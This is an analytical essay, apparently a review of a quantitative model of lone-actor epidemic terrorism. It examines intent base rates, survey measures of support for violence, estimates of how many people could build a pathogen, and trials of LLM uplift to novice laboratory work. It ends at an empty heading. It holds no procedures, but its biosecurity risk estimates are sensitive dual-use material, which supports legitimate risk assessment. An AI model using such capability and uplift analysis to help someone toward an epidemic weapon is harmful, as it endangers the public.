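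The estimate of the share of extremists who act uses data on better-documented groups. About 1.1% of Americans are Muslim, and the estimate assumes that 8% of them say suicide bombing in defence of Islam can be justified, which gives 184,800 people. At least 471 Americans joined foreign jihadist organisations over about 16 years, or 29 a year, so about 1 in 6,300 acted each year. At the other end of the range, the rate for far-right killings in the United States is 1 per 650,000 supporters of political murder.

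These endpoints measure different acts. People who join a foreign organisation have comrades and enter a war already under way, whereas Righetti's attacker works alone or with a few others. Using jihadist attacks inside the United States would give 1 in 115,500. Environmentalists are the only group in his comparison that resembles one of Torres's three types. He finds a single environmentalist terrorist in Britain between 2009 and 2019, which implies 1 in 4.6 million. This rate is well outside the range he uses, though a rate based on one case could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

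The share of violent attempts that aim at a pandemic, which is the last step in the estimate, seems high given that Kaczynski and Harris used bombs and guns.

If 1% of violent extremists in these groups aimed to cause a pandemic, rather than 22%, the estimate would fall to one attempt every 220 years. The share could be higher than 1% because people who want to kill nearly everyone can't do it with bombs and guns, but many people in these groups have other goals. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes four goals: killing much of the population, destroying civilisation, triggering a global war, and causing extinction. A person who wants to end industrial society might attack infrastructure and never consider using a disease.

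### Counting believers online

Righetti estimates the number of misanthropes from the sizes of online communities, because no direct count exists. An environmental forum on Reddit has about 1.6 million members, and polls suggest that 20 to 40 million Americans are mainstream environmentalists. Forums he classes as misanthropic have 90,000 to 200,000 members, or 5% to 12% as many as the environmental forum. Scaling up from this ratio, he estimates that 1 to 4 million Americans are misanthropes. The same method gives 4,000 to 800,000 followers of deep ecology, which values nature independently of its use to people, and at most 40,000 apocalyptic believers.

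These figures add up to more than his estimate of 450,000 people (range 100,000 to 1 million), since the misanthropes alone number at least a million. He warns that fringe forums probably attract more people who are joking than mainstream ones do. Discounting for them could explain the gap, but he doesn't say how large the discount should be. If there were 2 million believers and nothing else changed, the middle estimate would rise from 0.1 to 0.6 attempts a year.

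Internet searches, his other measure of size, give a very different estimate. People search for misanthropy 2.4 times as often as for the environment, which would imply at least 48 million American misanthropes, but many of those searching presumably just want to know what the word means. Forum membership also includes people whose beliefs don't imply a wish to kill anyone. His misanthropic forums include one for antinatalists, who think it wrong to have children, and his deep ecology forums include one for Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement committed to non-violence.

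### What surveys of extremists measure

Survey estimates of the share of each group that supports violence vary widely. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* reports that 26.2% of respondents in 2024 considered violence usually or always justifiable for at least one of 17 political objectives. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* reports 3% support for assault and 1.7% for murder.

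Some of that difference comes from the questions. "Violence" can mean a thrown punch or an assassination, and a list of 17 objectives gives careless respondents 17 chances to be counted as supporters. If a random answer had a one in five chance of counting as support, 98% of people answering at random would endorse at least one objective.

*Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) used four survey experiments with about 4,900 people to test how much careless answers affect measured support. Earlier surveys commonly asked how much respondents felt violence was justified, with five answers from "not at all" to "a great deal". Researchers counted every answer except "not at all" as support, so someone answering at random would appear to support violence 80% of the time. If nobody supported violence but 31% of the sample answered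 at random, measured support would be 24.8%.

In three of the experiments, participants read a news story about a specific attack and then had to name the state where it happened. Those who could not counted as disengaged. One story described a politically motivated murder, which 34% of disengaged respondents and 4.4% of the others called justified. Overall, the median of earlier estimates of support for partisan violence was 18.5%, compared with 2.9% for the new estimates.

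Leaving out disengaged people could hide some real supporters. Westwood and colleagues calculated that support for murder would be at most 6.86% if up to 20% of the disengaged truly approved. With no assumption about the disengaged, the upper limit is about 25%, so the low estimate assumes they aren't very different from everyone else. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025) describes a later survey in which Ryan Kennedy's team at Ohio State University used AI to ask follow-up questions and also found far fewer supporters of violence than recent polls had.

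Exaggerated survey results distort the belief route less than one might expect, because the calculation uses survey figures twice. Suppose only 2% of American Muslims, not 8%, really think suicide bombing can be justified. The number of extremists falls to a quarter, but 29 people a year still joined jihadist groups, so each extremist is four times as likely to act. If surveys exaggerate support among misanthropes by the same factor, the two errors cancel. The estimate is off when surveys exaggerate support more in one group than in the other.

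False answers probably distort estimates of these beliefs more than estimates of support for violence, because they matter most when the true share is tiny. Westwood and colleagues classed 2.7% of one sample as trolls, based on a question about being bitten by a shark, a very rare experience. Removing trolls and people who were just cheering for their party hardly changed average support for violence. But if 0.2% of Americans hold one of the beliefs Righetti has in mind, trolls outnumber them by more than ten to one. If one in ten trolls claimed to hold that belief, most of the people who reported it in a poll would not actually hold it.

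Even honest survey answers don't show how many people would attempt violence. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* (Wintemute, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found that most people who endorsed political violence were unwilling to take part in it. *Public opinion on civil war in the USA as of mid-2024* adds that even stated willingness is an imperfect predictor of violence. A model that starts from the number of people with extremist beliefs therefore needs a separate estimate of how many of them act.

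### Attackers without an ideology

Counting people who hold extremist beliefs misses anyone who wants to kill on a large scale for private reasons. Torres calls such people idiosyncratic actors and suggests they may be the most numerous type. One example is Marvin Heemeyer, who armoured a bulldozer after a zoning dispute and demolished buildings in his Colorado town. He put great effort into revenge but killed nobody except himself, and some residents believed he had tried not to hurt anyone. Torres asks what someone like Heemeyer might do with a grudge against all of civilisation and a far more powerful weapon. The case also shows that someone can be enraged and persistent without wanting to kill many people.

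Kallenborn and Ackerman explain why ideology matters less for individuals than for groups. Members of a group usually need a shared reason to destroy the world, and few belief systems provide one. An individual needs only a private reason, such as a delusion or despair that turns into hatred of everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would decide to exterminate humanity. They give no rate, and "a handful" does not clearly rule out either one in a billion per year (eight people a year worldwide) or one in 100 million (80 people a year).

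Estimating intent from extremist beliefs therefore works better for groups than for the lone attackers in Righetti's model. This is partly why he treats the result as a lower bound. The estimate could leave out many attackers, given that the twelve deadliest individual users of CBRN materials all had criminal motives. Rates based on shootings or pilot suicides avoid this problem because they include every act regardless of motive.

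### The appendix and the main tables

In his appendix, Righetti averages a rate based on past incidents, which he thinks is somewhat too high, and a rate based on beliefs, which he thinks is somewhat too low. He concludes that about one person in a billion would seriously pursue epidemic terrorism in a given year, with a range from 1 in 5 billion to 1 in 50 million. His estimate is close to the geometric average of 1 in 400 million, the rate for presidential plots, and 1 in 2.1 billion, the rate based on beliefs, which is about 1 in 900 million.

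The main model's rate for science graduates, 0.03 per million or 1 in 33 million, is 30 times the appendix's figure of one in a billion and above the top of the appendix's range. The appendix applies its own figure to the same 20 million graduates, so the gap can't be put down to graduates being more willing than the average person because their attempts are more likely to succeed. It estimates that these graduates would make one attempt every 25 years. That matches a rate of 1 in 500 million, the geometric midpoint of the stated range, whereas one in a billion would give one attempt every 50 years.

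The report's appendix and main table also give different rates for presidential plots. The appendix gives one plot per 400 million person-years, while the main table gives 32 per 400 million, which it rounds to 0.1 per million. The appendix figure fits the data, since 32 plots over about 14 billion person-years is one per 430 million. At the main table's rate, 175 million adults would produce 14 plots a year, which would make presidential plots as common as mass shootings of all kinds. The record would then contain more than a thousand plots since 1945.

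This second mismatch may explain much of the first. Righetti describes his main estimate as an overall judgement that gives reference classes more weight than forecasts, so there is no formula to check. But his estimate of 0.03 per million is almost exactly the geometric midpoint of his two main reference classes, 0.01 per million from weapons cases and 0.1 from other violence. Replacing 0.1 with the appendix's 0.0025 would move the midpoint to 0.005 per million, or 1 in 200 million. That would still differ from the appendix's estimate by a factor of five, and the appendix relies more on the lower belief-based rate.

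The main estimates also conflict with his view that epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer than the other violence. A tenth of the rate is 1 in 120 million for all mass shootings and 1 in 660 million for public ones, both well below the main estimate of 1 in 33 million. His rate for people with biology doctorates, 0.3 per million, is about the same as the undiscounted rate at which airline pilots deliberately crash their aircraft, although a pilot needs minutes and a biologist would need at least a month.

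Unrecorded plots could justify a rate above these limits, but we cannot tell from the record of weapons cases whether they do. The main rate fits the two recorded cases only if about nine in ten attempts went unrecorded. The appendix's rate predicts 0.6 attempts over the same 630 million person-years, and would produce two or more about 13% of the time. A rate of 1 in 200 million predicts about three. A thirtyfold change in the intent rate changes the expected number of attacks by science graduates thirtyfold.

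## How many people would be able to do it?

Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people worldwide would be capable of carrying out his scenario, with a 90% credible interval from 23,000 to 405,000. The estimate depends partly on how many people hold certain degrees, and governments publish good data on that. The laboratory and operational success rates are based mostly on judgement, although a 2025 randomised trial produced some direct evidence about novices.

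### Education and money

The population estimates begin with American graduates because the data on them are the most reliable. The first row below shows how many Americans join each group in a year. The second row shows how many of these yearly cohorts are of working age today.

| Step | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans per yearly cohort | 2,600 | 435,000 | 4 million |
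| Effective number of cohorts | 16 | 25 | 40 |
| Share with enough money | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Multiplier from the US to the world | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Product | 87,000 | 23 million | 192 million |
| Righetti's final estimate | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |

His layout leaves some doubt about which wealth share and multiplier apply to STEM graduates, but these values reproduce his totals. He uses up to 45 working-age cohorts, but fewer for graduates because their degrees used to be rarer and older courses may have taught less relevant skills. He derives the multipliers from the US share of the world's high earners, research spending and universities.

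The figure of four million "others" comes from doubling the number of Americans who get a bachelor's degree each year. The 210 million Americans aged 15 to 64 average 4.2 million per year of age, so four million is nearly everyone of a given age and includes many people already in the other two columns. This overlap has little effect because the model's rates for "others" are so low.

The adjustment to the first column matters more. Righetti raised the number of PhDs from 87,000 to 150,000, partly after comparing it with private figures that outsiders can't check, including some from a biosecurity consultancy. With 87,000, the expected number of attacks would be about 0.0062 a year instead of 0.0087.

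He also lowered the wealth shares because terrorists tend to be younger and poorer than average, so this adjustment reflects attackers rather than people in general. He notes that narrowing the population this way may change the intent rate that applies to it.

### How long people keep trying

Among people who reach the model's one-month threshold, about half of those remaining drop out each time the length of the effort doubles, by Righetti's estimate. With t in months, this is

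share still trying after t months ≈ 1 ÷ t

The formula gives 33% at three months, 17% at six, 8% at a year and 4% at two years, within a percentage point of the values in his table.

The evidence behind the curve is indirect. In the terrorist plots and biological crimes that Rose Hadshar coded for him, 46–58% of planning efforts lasted three months and 5–45% lasted a year. He also used Gill and colleagues' 2014 dataset of lone-actor terrorists. About half of the terrorists did something as demanding as firearms training, and about a quarter did something like raising money. He had to guess how many months of work each activity represented, and nearly all the cases were shootings or bombings. Both sources probably make attackers look too persistent, because someone who gives up after six weeks rarely enters a dataset. The specialists and forecasters he surveyed expected attackers to give up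 sooner, with 5% lasting a year.

Persistence matters because novices need a long time to succeed. The median survey answer gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of laboratory success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Combining these chances with the curve gives the overall rate:

| Effort before stopping | Share of those who start | Chance of success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
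| Under 3 months | 68% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
| A year or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |
| Everyone | 100% | | 0.97% |

The 8% who last a year therefore account for 58% of the successes (Righetti's own figure is 63%). Even if AI made everyone in this group certain to succeed, the overall success rate would rise only to 8.4%.

In Righetti's main AI scenario, the success rate for STEM graduates rises from 1% to 11%. He defines the scenario by a trial in which AI raises the share who succeed within three months by ten percentage points. But most participants in a trial stay to the end, while only 32% of his attackers would last three months. If AI adds ten points for people who last at least that long and nothing for those who quit earlier, the overall rate rises by 3.2 points, to about 4%. Reaching 11% would then take an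 average gain of 31 points among those who stay. The 11% rate is still possible if the most persistent gain far more than the trial measured, or if AI makes the work so quick that early quitters succeed too, but the trial result alone would not show that either is true.

### Success in the laboratory

The experts whom Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about laboratory success. Some thought even a biology PhD would struggle with a virus outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources. His numerical sources disagree as well:

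| Source | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of 12 experts (Rose and colleagues, 2024) | 55–75% | 0–5% |
| Survey medians combined with persistence | 11% | 1% |
| Error rates in other technical work | 13% | 0.02% |
| Righetti's estimate | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) |

The panel's figure for PhDs refers to "highly skilled individuals", who may be a more select group. The error-rate method, which Righetti treats only as a sanity check, is very sensitive to its inputs. If a procedure has 14 hard steps and a 3% chance of a mistake at each (a typical rate in surgery), the chance of completing it without a mistake is 0.97^14, or 65%. With a 10% chance of a mistake at each step, it would be 23%.

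None of these sources covers people without a science degree. There are 200 million of them, so 100,000 could do the laboratory work under his figure of 0.05%, or 200,000 under his figure of 0.1%.

### Success outside the laboratory

Someone who could do the work in a ready-made laboratory might still fail to set one up, or be arrested first. In the Maryland CBRN database of earlier plots, Righetti counts 10 successes among 48 individuals who pursued a biological agent, or 21%. Many of the others presumably failed because they couldn't make the agent, and the model's laboratory rate already includes that difficulty. The chance of operational success for someone who can do the laboratory work should therefore be higher than 21%.

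Evidence on the competence of lone-actor terrorists is mixed. Righetti cites research finding that many are incompetent and make operational mistakes. Only about a quarter of terrorist attacks in Europe and a tenth of those in the United States killed anyone, though some of the attackers may not have intended to. Many lone actors also reveal their plans. In the studies he cites, 21% shared some details of the attack (Ellis and colleagues, 2016), 26% disclosed specific intentions (Schuurman and colleagues, 2018), and 76% leaked something under a broader definition of leaking (Hamm and Spaaij, 2015).

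He treats leaking specific plans as a proxy for failure, which limits operational success to at most 74–80%. Under the broad definition, the limit would be 24%. Neither figure is a true upper limit, because a leak stops an attack only if somebody hears it, takes it seriously and reports it in time. Smith and colleagues (2015) found that lone actors lasted an average of 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and arrest, and 80% lasted more than a year. On that evidence, police would not interrupt most projects of the length the model requires, although some of these people may have done very little in the meantime.

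Righetti estimates about 65% for PhDs, who have a plausible reason to be doing biology, and 26% or 33% for everyone else. Multiplying the central values in his detailed tables gives 19,500 capable PhDs, 52,000 STEM graduates and 26,000 others. The total of 97,500 is close to 89,000, which is probably the median of his simulations. The tables also list simulated results for each group (22,000, 100,000 and 49,000), which add up to 171,000. These look more like means, and the medians of skewed quantities do not generally add up to the median of their total. The summary table's rates, with 0.1% laboratory success for "others", give 152,000.

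### The novice laboratory trial

When Righetti wrote his report, he knew of no public study of how well non-experts perform in a laboratory. He then helped run one, as a senior author of *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use large language models (LLMs) as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

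Participants worked alone, without instruction, in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks. Staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each person was in.

Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that forecasters had expected 27% with LLMs and 12% without. Two more successes in the LLM group would have put it ahead. A 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from about 10 percentage points worse with LLMs to 7 points better. A ten-point gain on these tasks is therefore unlikely with the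 models of mid-2025, but LLMs could still have doubled the success rate.

Other measures favoured the LLM group. It did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that LLMs made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

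Applying the factor of 1.32 to everyone except PhDs in Righetti's baseline raises the expected number of attacks from 0.0087 to 0.0095 a year. The top of the interval, 2.35, would raise it to 0.0122. The trial didn't test PhDs, so neither calculation includes any benefit to them. In Righetti's AI scenario, PhDs' laboratory success doubles from 20% to 40%, which alone would add 0.006 attacks a year, more than applying 2.35 to everyone else would. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a co-author calls for researchers to start piloting trials with experts now.

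The trial also provides a baseline for novices without AI. Their 6.6% success rate looks much higher than Righetti's 1% for STEM graduates, especially since they had only 156 hours, about a month of full-time work. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine them into a complete procedure. They also paid participants by the hour, and 84% attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, whereas nearly half of the attackers on Righetti's curve give up within eight weeks. His 1% would still be about right if one in seven people who finished the separate tasks could also complete the whole procedure, but nobody has measured that share.

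The trial could also understate what novices can do. Participants could use their tools only during the sessions, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image to the models. In its commentary, METR adds that people may learn to use these systems better over time and that other developers may build more useful tools on top of them. METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

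### Newer models and other studies

In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes the result as a snapshot of mid-2025. Models have improved a great deal since then. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reanalyses the participants' conversations and notebooks to see whether bad advice or poor manual skill had held them back.

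They looked at one core task, which began with planning at a computer. Of the 77 people with LLMs, 60 got as far as requesting materials, and the original coding counted 56 of them as having chosen the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so about four in five seemed to have failed at the hands-on work. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29). The models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

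If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. With the other two tasks unchanged, the share who completed the whole sequence might have doubled to about 10%. This probably overstates the effect, because the people who found a workable plan despite bad advice were probably more capable than the rest. It is still a reason not to use the 2025 result as an estimate for current models.

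Tests on paper or at a computer tend to show larger effects than laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a headline multiplier of 4.16, which appears to be a ratio of odds, since accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. Multiplying a laboratory success rate by 4.16 would be a mistake, because a success rate is a probability rather than odds, and because the study measured performance on computer-based tasks rather than laboratory work.

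Written attack plans are closer to the operational side of the risk model. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had specialists grade plans that non-experts wrote with and without a pre-release language model. They confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. This result gives no reason to raise the operational success rate for biological weapons, though a plan's grade is weak evidence about whether anyone could carry it out.

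*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than complete novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this in their cell-culture task, but they had few experienced participants.

### Why averages mislead

People who succeed at one difficult stage are more likely to succeed at the next. Suppose 10% of a group have a 50% chance at each of two stages and the other 90% have a 1% chance at each. The average success rate is 5.9% per stage, and multiplying the two averages gives 0.35%. In fact, 2.5% of the group would pass both stages, about seven times as many, and nearly all of them would come from the 10% with the higher chance.

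A model therefore needs the operational success rate among people who have already succeeded in the laboratory. Righetti adjusts for this by judgement, without a formal correlation. He notes that the adjustment would be unnecessary if laboratory success were mostly luck. The trial gives some support for a correlation, because the statistical model that Hong and colleagues chose for its predictive accuracy allowed some participants to be more skilled than others across all the tasks.

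Ability and intent raise the same problem. For a population of N people,

expected attacks = N × (average ability × average intent + covariance)

where ability is a person's chance of succeeding if they try, intent is their chance of trying that year, and the covariance is positive if abler people are also more willing. In Righetti's summary table, 152,000 of 220 million people are capable, and the average intent rate across all 220 million is 0.012 per million. Multiplying those two figures gives 0.0018 attacks a year. Calculating each education group separately gives 0.0087, nearly five times as many, because he assumes that PhDs are both the most able and the most willing.

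There is little evidence for that second assumption, and some evidence contradicts it. *The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with a general population sample of 2,108 people. The terrorists were more likely to be unemployed, to have low self-control and to have a history of substance abuse, and less likely to have been to university. People with these traits would probably be worse than average at a year of careful laboratory work. Binder's data on individual CBRN attackers suggest that they were more educated, but most of the records don't include education.

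The same issue arises within each group. People who volunteer for a trial and turn up on time for eight weeks may not resemble the few graduates who want to cause an epidemic. If willing STEM graduates were half as likely to succeed as other STEM graduates, the expected number of successful attacks by them would halve, even if the number of capable people stayed the same.

Growth in the capable population can be a poor measure of growth in risk. With the laboratory rates from Righetti's AI scenario and everything else at baseline, the capable population grows about ninefold, from 152,000 to 1.4 million, but expected attacks grow less than fivefold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups with lower assumed intent. The PhDs' share of attacks falls from 70% to 30%. Righetti's scenario also doubles the intent rate for everyone except PhDs, a separate assumption about whether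 easier attacks attract more people.

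## What do experts and forecasters estimate when asked directly?

Righetti's model assumes that people with biology doctorates are ten times as willing to attempt an attack as science graduates. Neither the weapons cases nor the research on lone attackers gives that assumption much support. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts. The median answers to its question about intent imply several serious attempts to cause an epidemic every year. Righetti worked on the survey but gave those answers little weight in his own model.

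### The forecasts of overall risk

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited the study's experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering biology consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. About 78% had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. That background should help them judge how hard the biology is, but it is much less relevant to estimating how many people want to cause an epidemic.

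On the main question, the median expert estimated a 0.3% probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. This event is much broader than the one in Righetti's model because it includes laboratory accidents and isn't limited to lone attackers.

Participants then gave new forecasts for 13 scenarios in which AI systems reached a given level of ability. The experts' median forecast rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. It was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also adopted strong safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. The superforecasters' results were similar.

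Oddly, the experts gave the first scenario the higher forecast. A test score is only a sign of what people might be able to do, whereas the second scenario assumes that a vast number of people can do it. The experts may have thought that a system so good at troubleshooting would also help trained biologists, or the difference may be noise. Either way, it is a reason not to read much into the exact figures.

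By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team on the troubleshooting test, which most participants had expected to happen after 2030. The conditional forecast therefore implied a 1.5% risk for 2028. But when Parry and colleagues asked 77 other experts and superforecasters about nearly the same risk some months later, the median was again 0.3%. The two surveys are only roughly comparable, because they drew on different samples and the second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, the predicted fivefold increase did not appear, which suggests that people are poor at predicting how much a test result will change their minds.

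A median also doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed. In the later survey, a quarter of them put the risk below 0.005% and another quarter put it above 1%, so the middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range.

### The question about intent

Williams and colleagues also asked what proportion of people in each of several groups would spend at least a month of 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon, with real intent to kill more than 10,000 people. This is nearly the same quantity as the intent rate in Righetti's model. The table applies the answers reported in his appendix to the populations he assumes.

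| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Range | 1 in 30 million to 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| People in the model | 150,000 | 20 million |
| Attempts per year at the median | 1.5 | 2 |
| Attempts per year across the range | 0.005 to 5 | 0.2 to 200 |
| Attempts per year at Righetti's own rates | 0.045 | 0.6 |

The survey's medians imply 3.5 serious attempts a year, compared with 0.65 at Righetti's rates. The survey's figure for STEM graduates is only about three times Righetti's, but its figure for PhDs, who account for most of the attacks in his baseline, is 33 times his.

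By contrast, almost all the experts whom Righetti interviewed called the motive exceptionally rare, and several described attempts as plausible once-in-a-generation events. If a generation is 25 years, 3.5 attempts a year is nearly 90 times that rate. The form of the question may explain some of the gap, because few people have any feel for the difference between 0.001% and 0.00001%, and each misplaced zero changes the answer tenfold. When Righetti later asked reviewers for estimates, he gave them familiar probabilities to compare against, such as the one-in-a-million chance of being struck by lightning in a given year. The median answer for the chance that a biologist starts work on an epidemic weapon is ten times as high.

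The public record contains far fewer cases than the survey's rates imply. With today's populations, those rates would produce about 105 attempts in thirty years, 60 by STEM graduates and 45 by PhDs. The record has between 2 and 6.5 cases by STEM graduates, depending on how strictly one counts, so if the survey's rates are right, it is missing between 89% and 97% of their attempts. Some specialists believe the public count of ricin cases is too low by a similar factor.

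For PhDs, the only candidate is the disputed case of Bruce Ivins. If it counts, the PhD figure implies that the record includes one attempt in 45. Chance could explain part of this gap. A single recorded case is compatible with an expected number as high as 4.7, in which case only nine in ten attempts would have to be missing from the record. Biologists may also be harder to detect than other people, because they have an ordinary reason to be in a laboratory. Even so, the PhD figure can be right only if PhD attackers are unusually secretive and chance also kept the number of recorded cases low.

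### Do the panel's answers fit together?

The same respondents estimated how long attackers would persist and how likely they would be to succeed in the laboratory. As the previous section described, these medians combine to success rates of about 11% for PhDs and 1% for STEM graduates. Using Righetti's operational success rates (67% and 33%) and his 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic, the survey's intent figures give

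(1.5 × 11% × 67% + 2 × 1% × 33%) × 20% ≈ 2.3% a year

Righetti defines an epidemic as causing at least 10,000 deaths, but nearly all the epidemics in his model kill more than 100,000 people, so his result can be roughly compared with the experts' overall forecast of 0.3%. His result is about eight times as high, even though the experts' forecast also covers accidents, governments and organised groups.

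Assuming that attackers are less likely to succeed would narrow the gap. The survey asked about one major operational obstacle facing STEM graduates, and the median expert thought only 10% would get past it. Applying that 10% to everyone lowers the result to 0.37%, which is still slightly above the panel's total, even though that total also includes every other source of risk.

The AI scenario has the same problem. If two STEM graduates a year made a serious attempt and half could do the laboratory work, the same multiplication would give 6.6% a year, or 2% with the lower operational rate. The experts forecast 1.25%.

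Part of the inconsistency may come from combining medians, because the median answers to different questions can come from different respondents. Suppose three people estimate the number of attempts a year at 0.1, 2 and 5, and the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic at 5%, 0.1% and 2%. Their estimates imply annual risks of 0.5%, 0.2% and 10%, with a median of 0.5%. Multiplying the median number of attempts (2) by the median chance (2%) gives 4%, eight times as much. Multiplying each respondent's answers before taking a median would avoid this problem. If the gap remained, it would show that many respondents had not connected their view of the attackers with their view of the risk.

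### Was Righetti right to set these answers aside?

Righetti treats the survey as an upper bound on intent. He found some answers unreasonably high and suspects that those respondents misread the question. Two people gave a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean 150 biology PhDs, or 20,000 STEM graduates, working on an epidemic weapon each year. He also calls a multiplication behind the survey figures "hacky" and says he doesn't fully trust it.

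Two absurd answers barely move the median in a group of 68, so they are a weak reason to distrust it. They matter only as a sign that other people may have misunderstood the question in less obvious ways. The PhD figure's conflicts with the public record and the panel's own forecasts are better reasons to think it is too high.

However, "upper bound" is a strong term for the survey median, which half the respondents matched or exceeded. That median is 10 per million, while Righetti's 90% credible interval for PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3 per million. If his uncertainty is lognormal, he sees only about a 0.6% chance that the rate is 10 per million or higher. That seems too confident, given how little evidence there is on intent among PhDs.

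A modeller who shares his doubts could still give the survey some weight. The mean of Righetti's distribution for PhDs is about 0.8 per million. Giving that 90% of the weight and the survey median 10% produces a mean of 1.7 per million, which roughly doubles the expected number of attacks by PhDs. Giving both survey medians full weight would raise his baseline from 0.0087 attacks a year to about 0.21, and the annual probability of an epidemic to about 4%. At that rate, 15 years without an epidemic would still be more likely than not, so the absence of one can't show that the survey medians are too high.

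The survey fits his estimate for STEM graduates much better. Its median of 0.1 per million is inside his interval of 0.003 to 0.3, and the number of missing plots it implies is plausible, so he had less reason to set the survey aside for this group.

### The eleven reviewers

Righetti also asked six experts and five superforecasters to check his model in March and April 2025. The experts included Gary Ackerman, who has studied terrorists' use of unconventional weapons, and Kathleen Vogel, who has written sceptically about biological threats. Righetti recruited the experts by convenience but looked for people whose published views differed. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters for the quality of their answers in the larger survey. He paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400 for about five hours' work.

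The reviewers read a draft of his evidence and reasoning, including his estimates. They gave a 5th and a 95th percentile for each factor in the model, and an online tool showed them the overall estimate their numbers implied. They could then give a different overall estimate if they thought the model's result was misleading. Finally, they saw a summary of everyone's answers and could revise their own, as in a Delphi study.

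The superforecasters' median estimate for the annual probability of an epidemic was 0.1%, with an interval from 0.01% to 1%, while Righetti's estimate was 0.15%. In his main AI scenario, they estimated 0.6% and he estimated 1.05%. The superforecasters chose somewhat higher intent rates than he did. For STEM graduates, their median range was 0.01 to 1 per million, with a geometric midpoint of 0.1 per million, the same as the median in the larger survey.

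This is weaker support for the model than it looks, because the reviewers had Righetti's figures in front of them. People who see a number before they make an estimate tend to stay close to it, an effect known as anchoring. Righetti acknowledges the trade-off that respondents to the larger survey saw neither his figures nor his evidence. If the reviewers' estimates were closer to his than the first panel's were, the reviewers may have learned something from the case histories, or they may simply have adjusted his numbers a little. The five superforecasters answered both surveys, so comparing their individual answers would show how far each had moved, but not why.

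The intervals also understate how much the reviewers disagreed, because Righetti took the median of their 5th percentiles and the median of their 95th percentiles. These medians show how uncertain a typical reviewer was. For some factors, one reviewer's whole interval was above another's.

Reviewers disagreed about intent in their written comments, although the medians don't show it. One argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalised, because they tend to be better off and less prone to religious extremism. Three others made similar points, while two argued the opposite. So four of the six who commented on this rejected the reasoning behind Righetti's high rate for PhDs. If PhDs were only as willing as STEM graduates, his baseline would fall from 0.0087 attacks a year to 0.0033.

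The closeness of Righetti's 0.15% to the larger panel's 0.3% is also weak evidence about intent, because models with very different assumptions about attackers can reach similar totals. Righetti had not seen the panel's figure when he made his estimate, which makes the match more impressive. But the panel was forecasting a broader event, and its median intent rate for PhDs was 33 times his.

### How accurate have such forecasts been?

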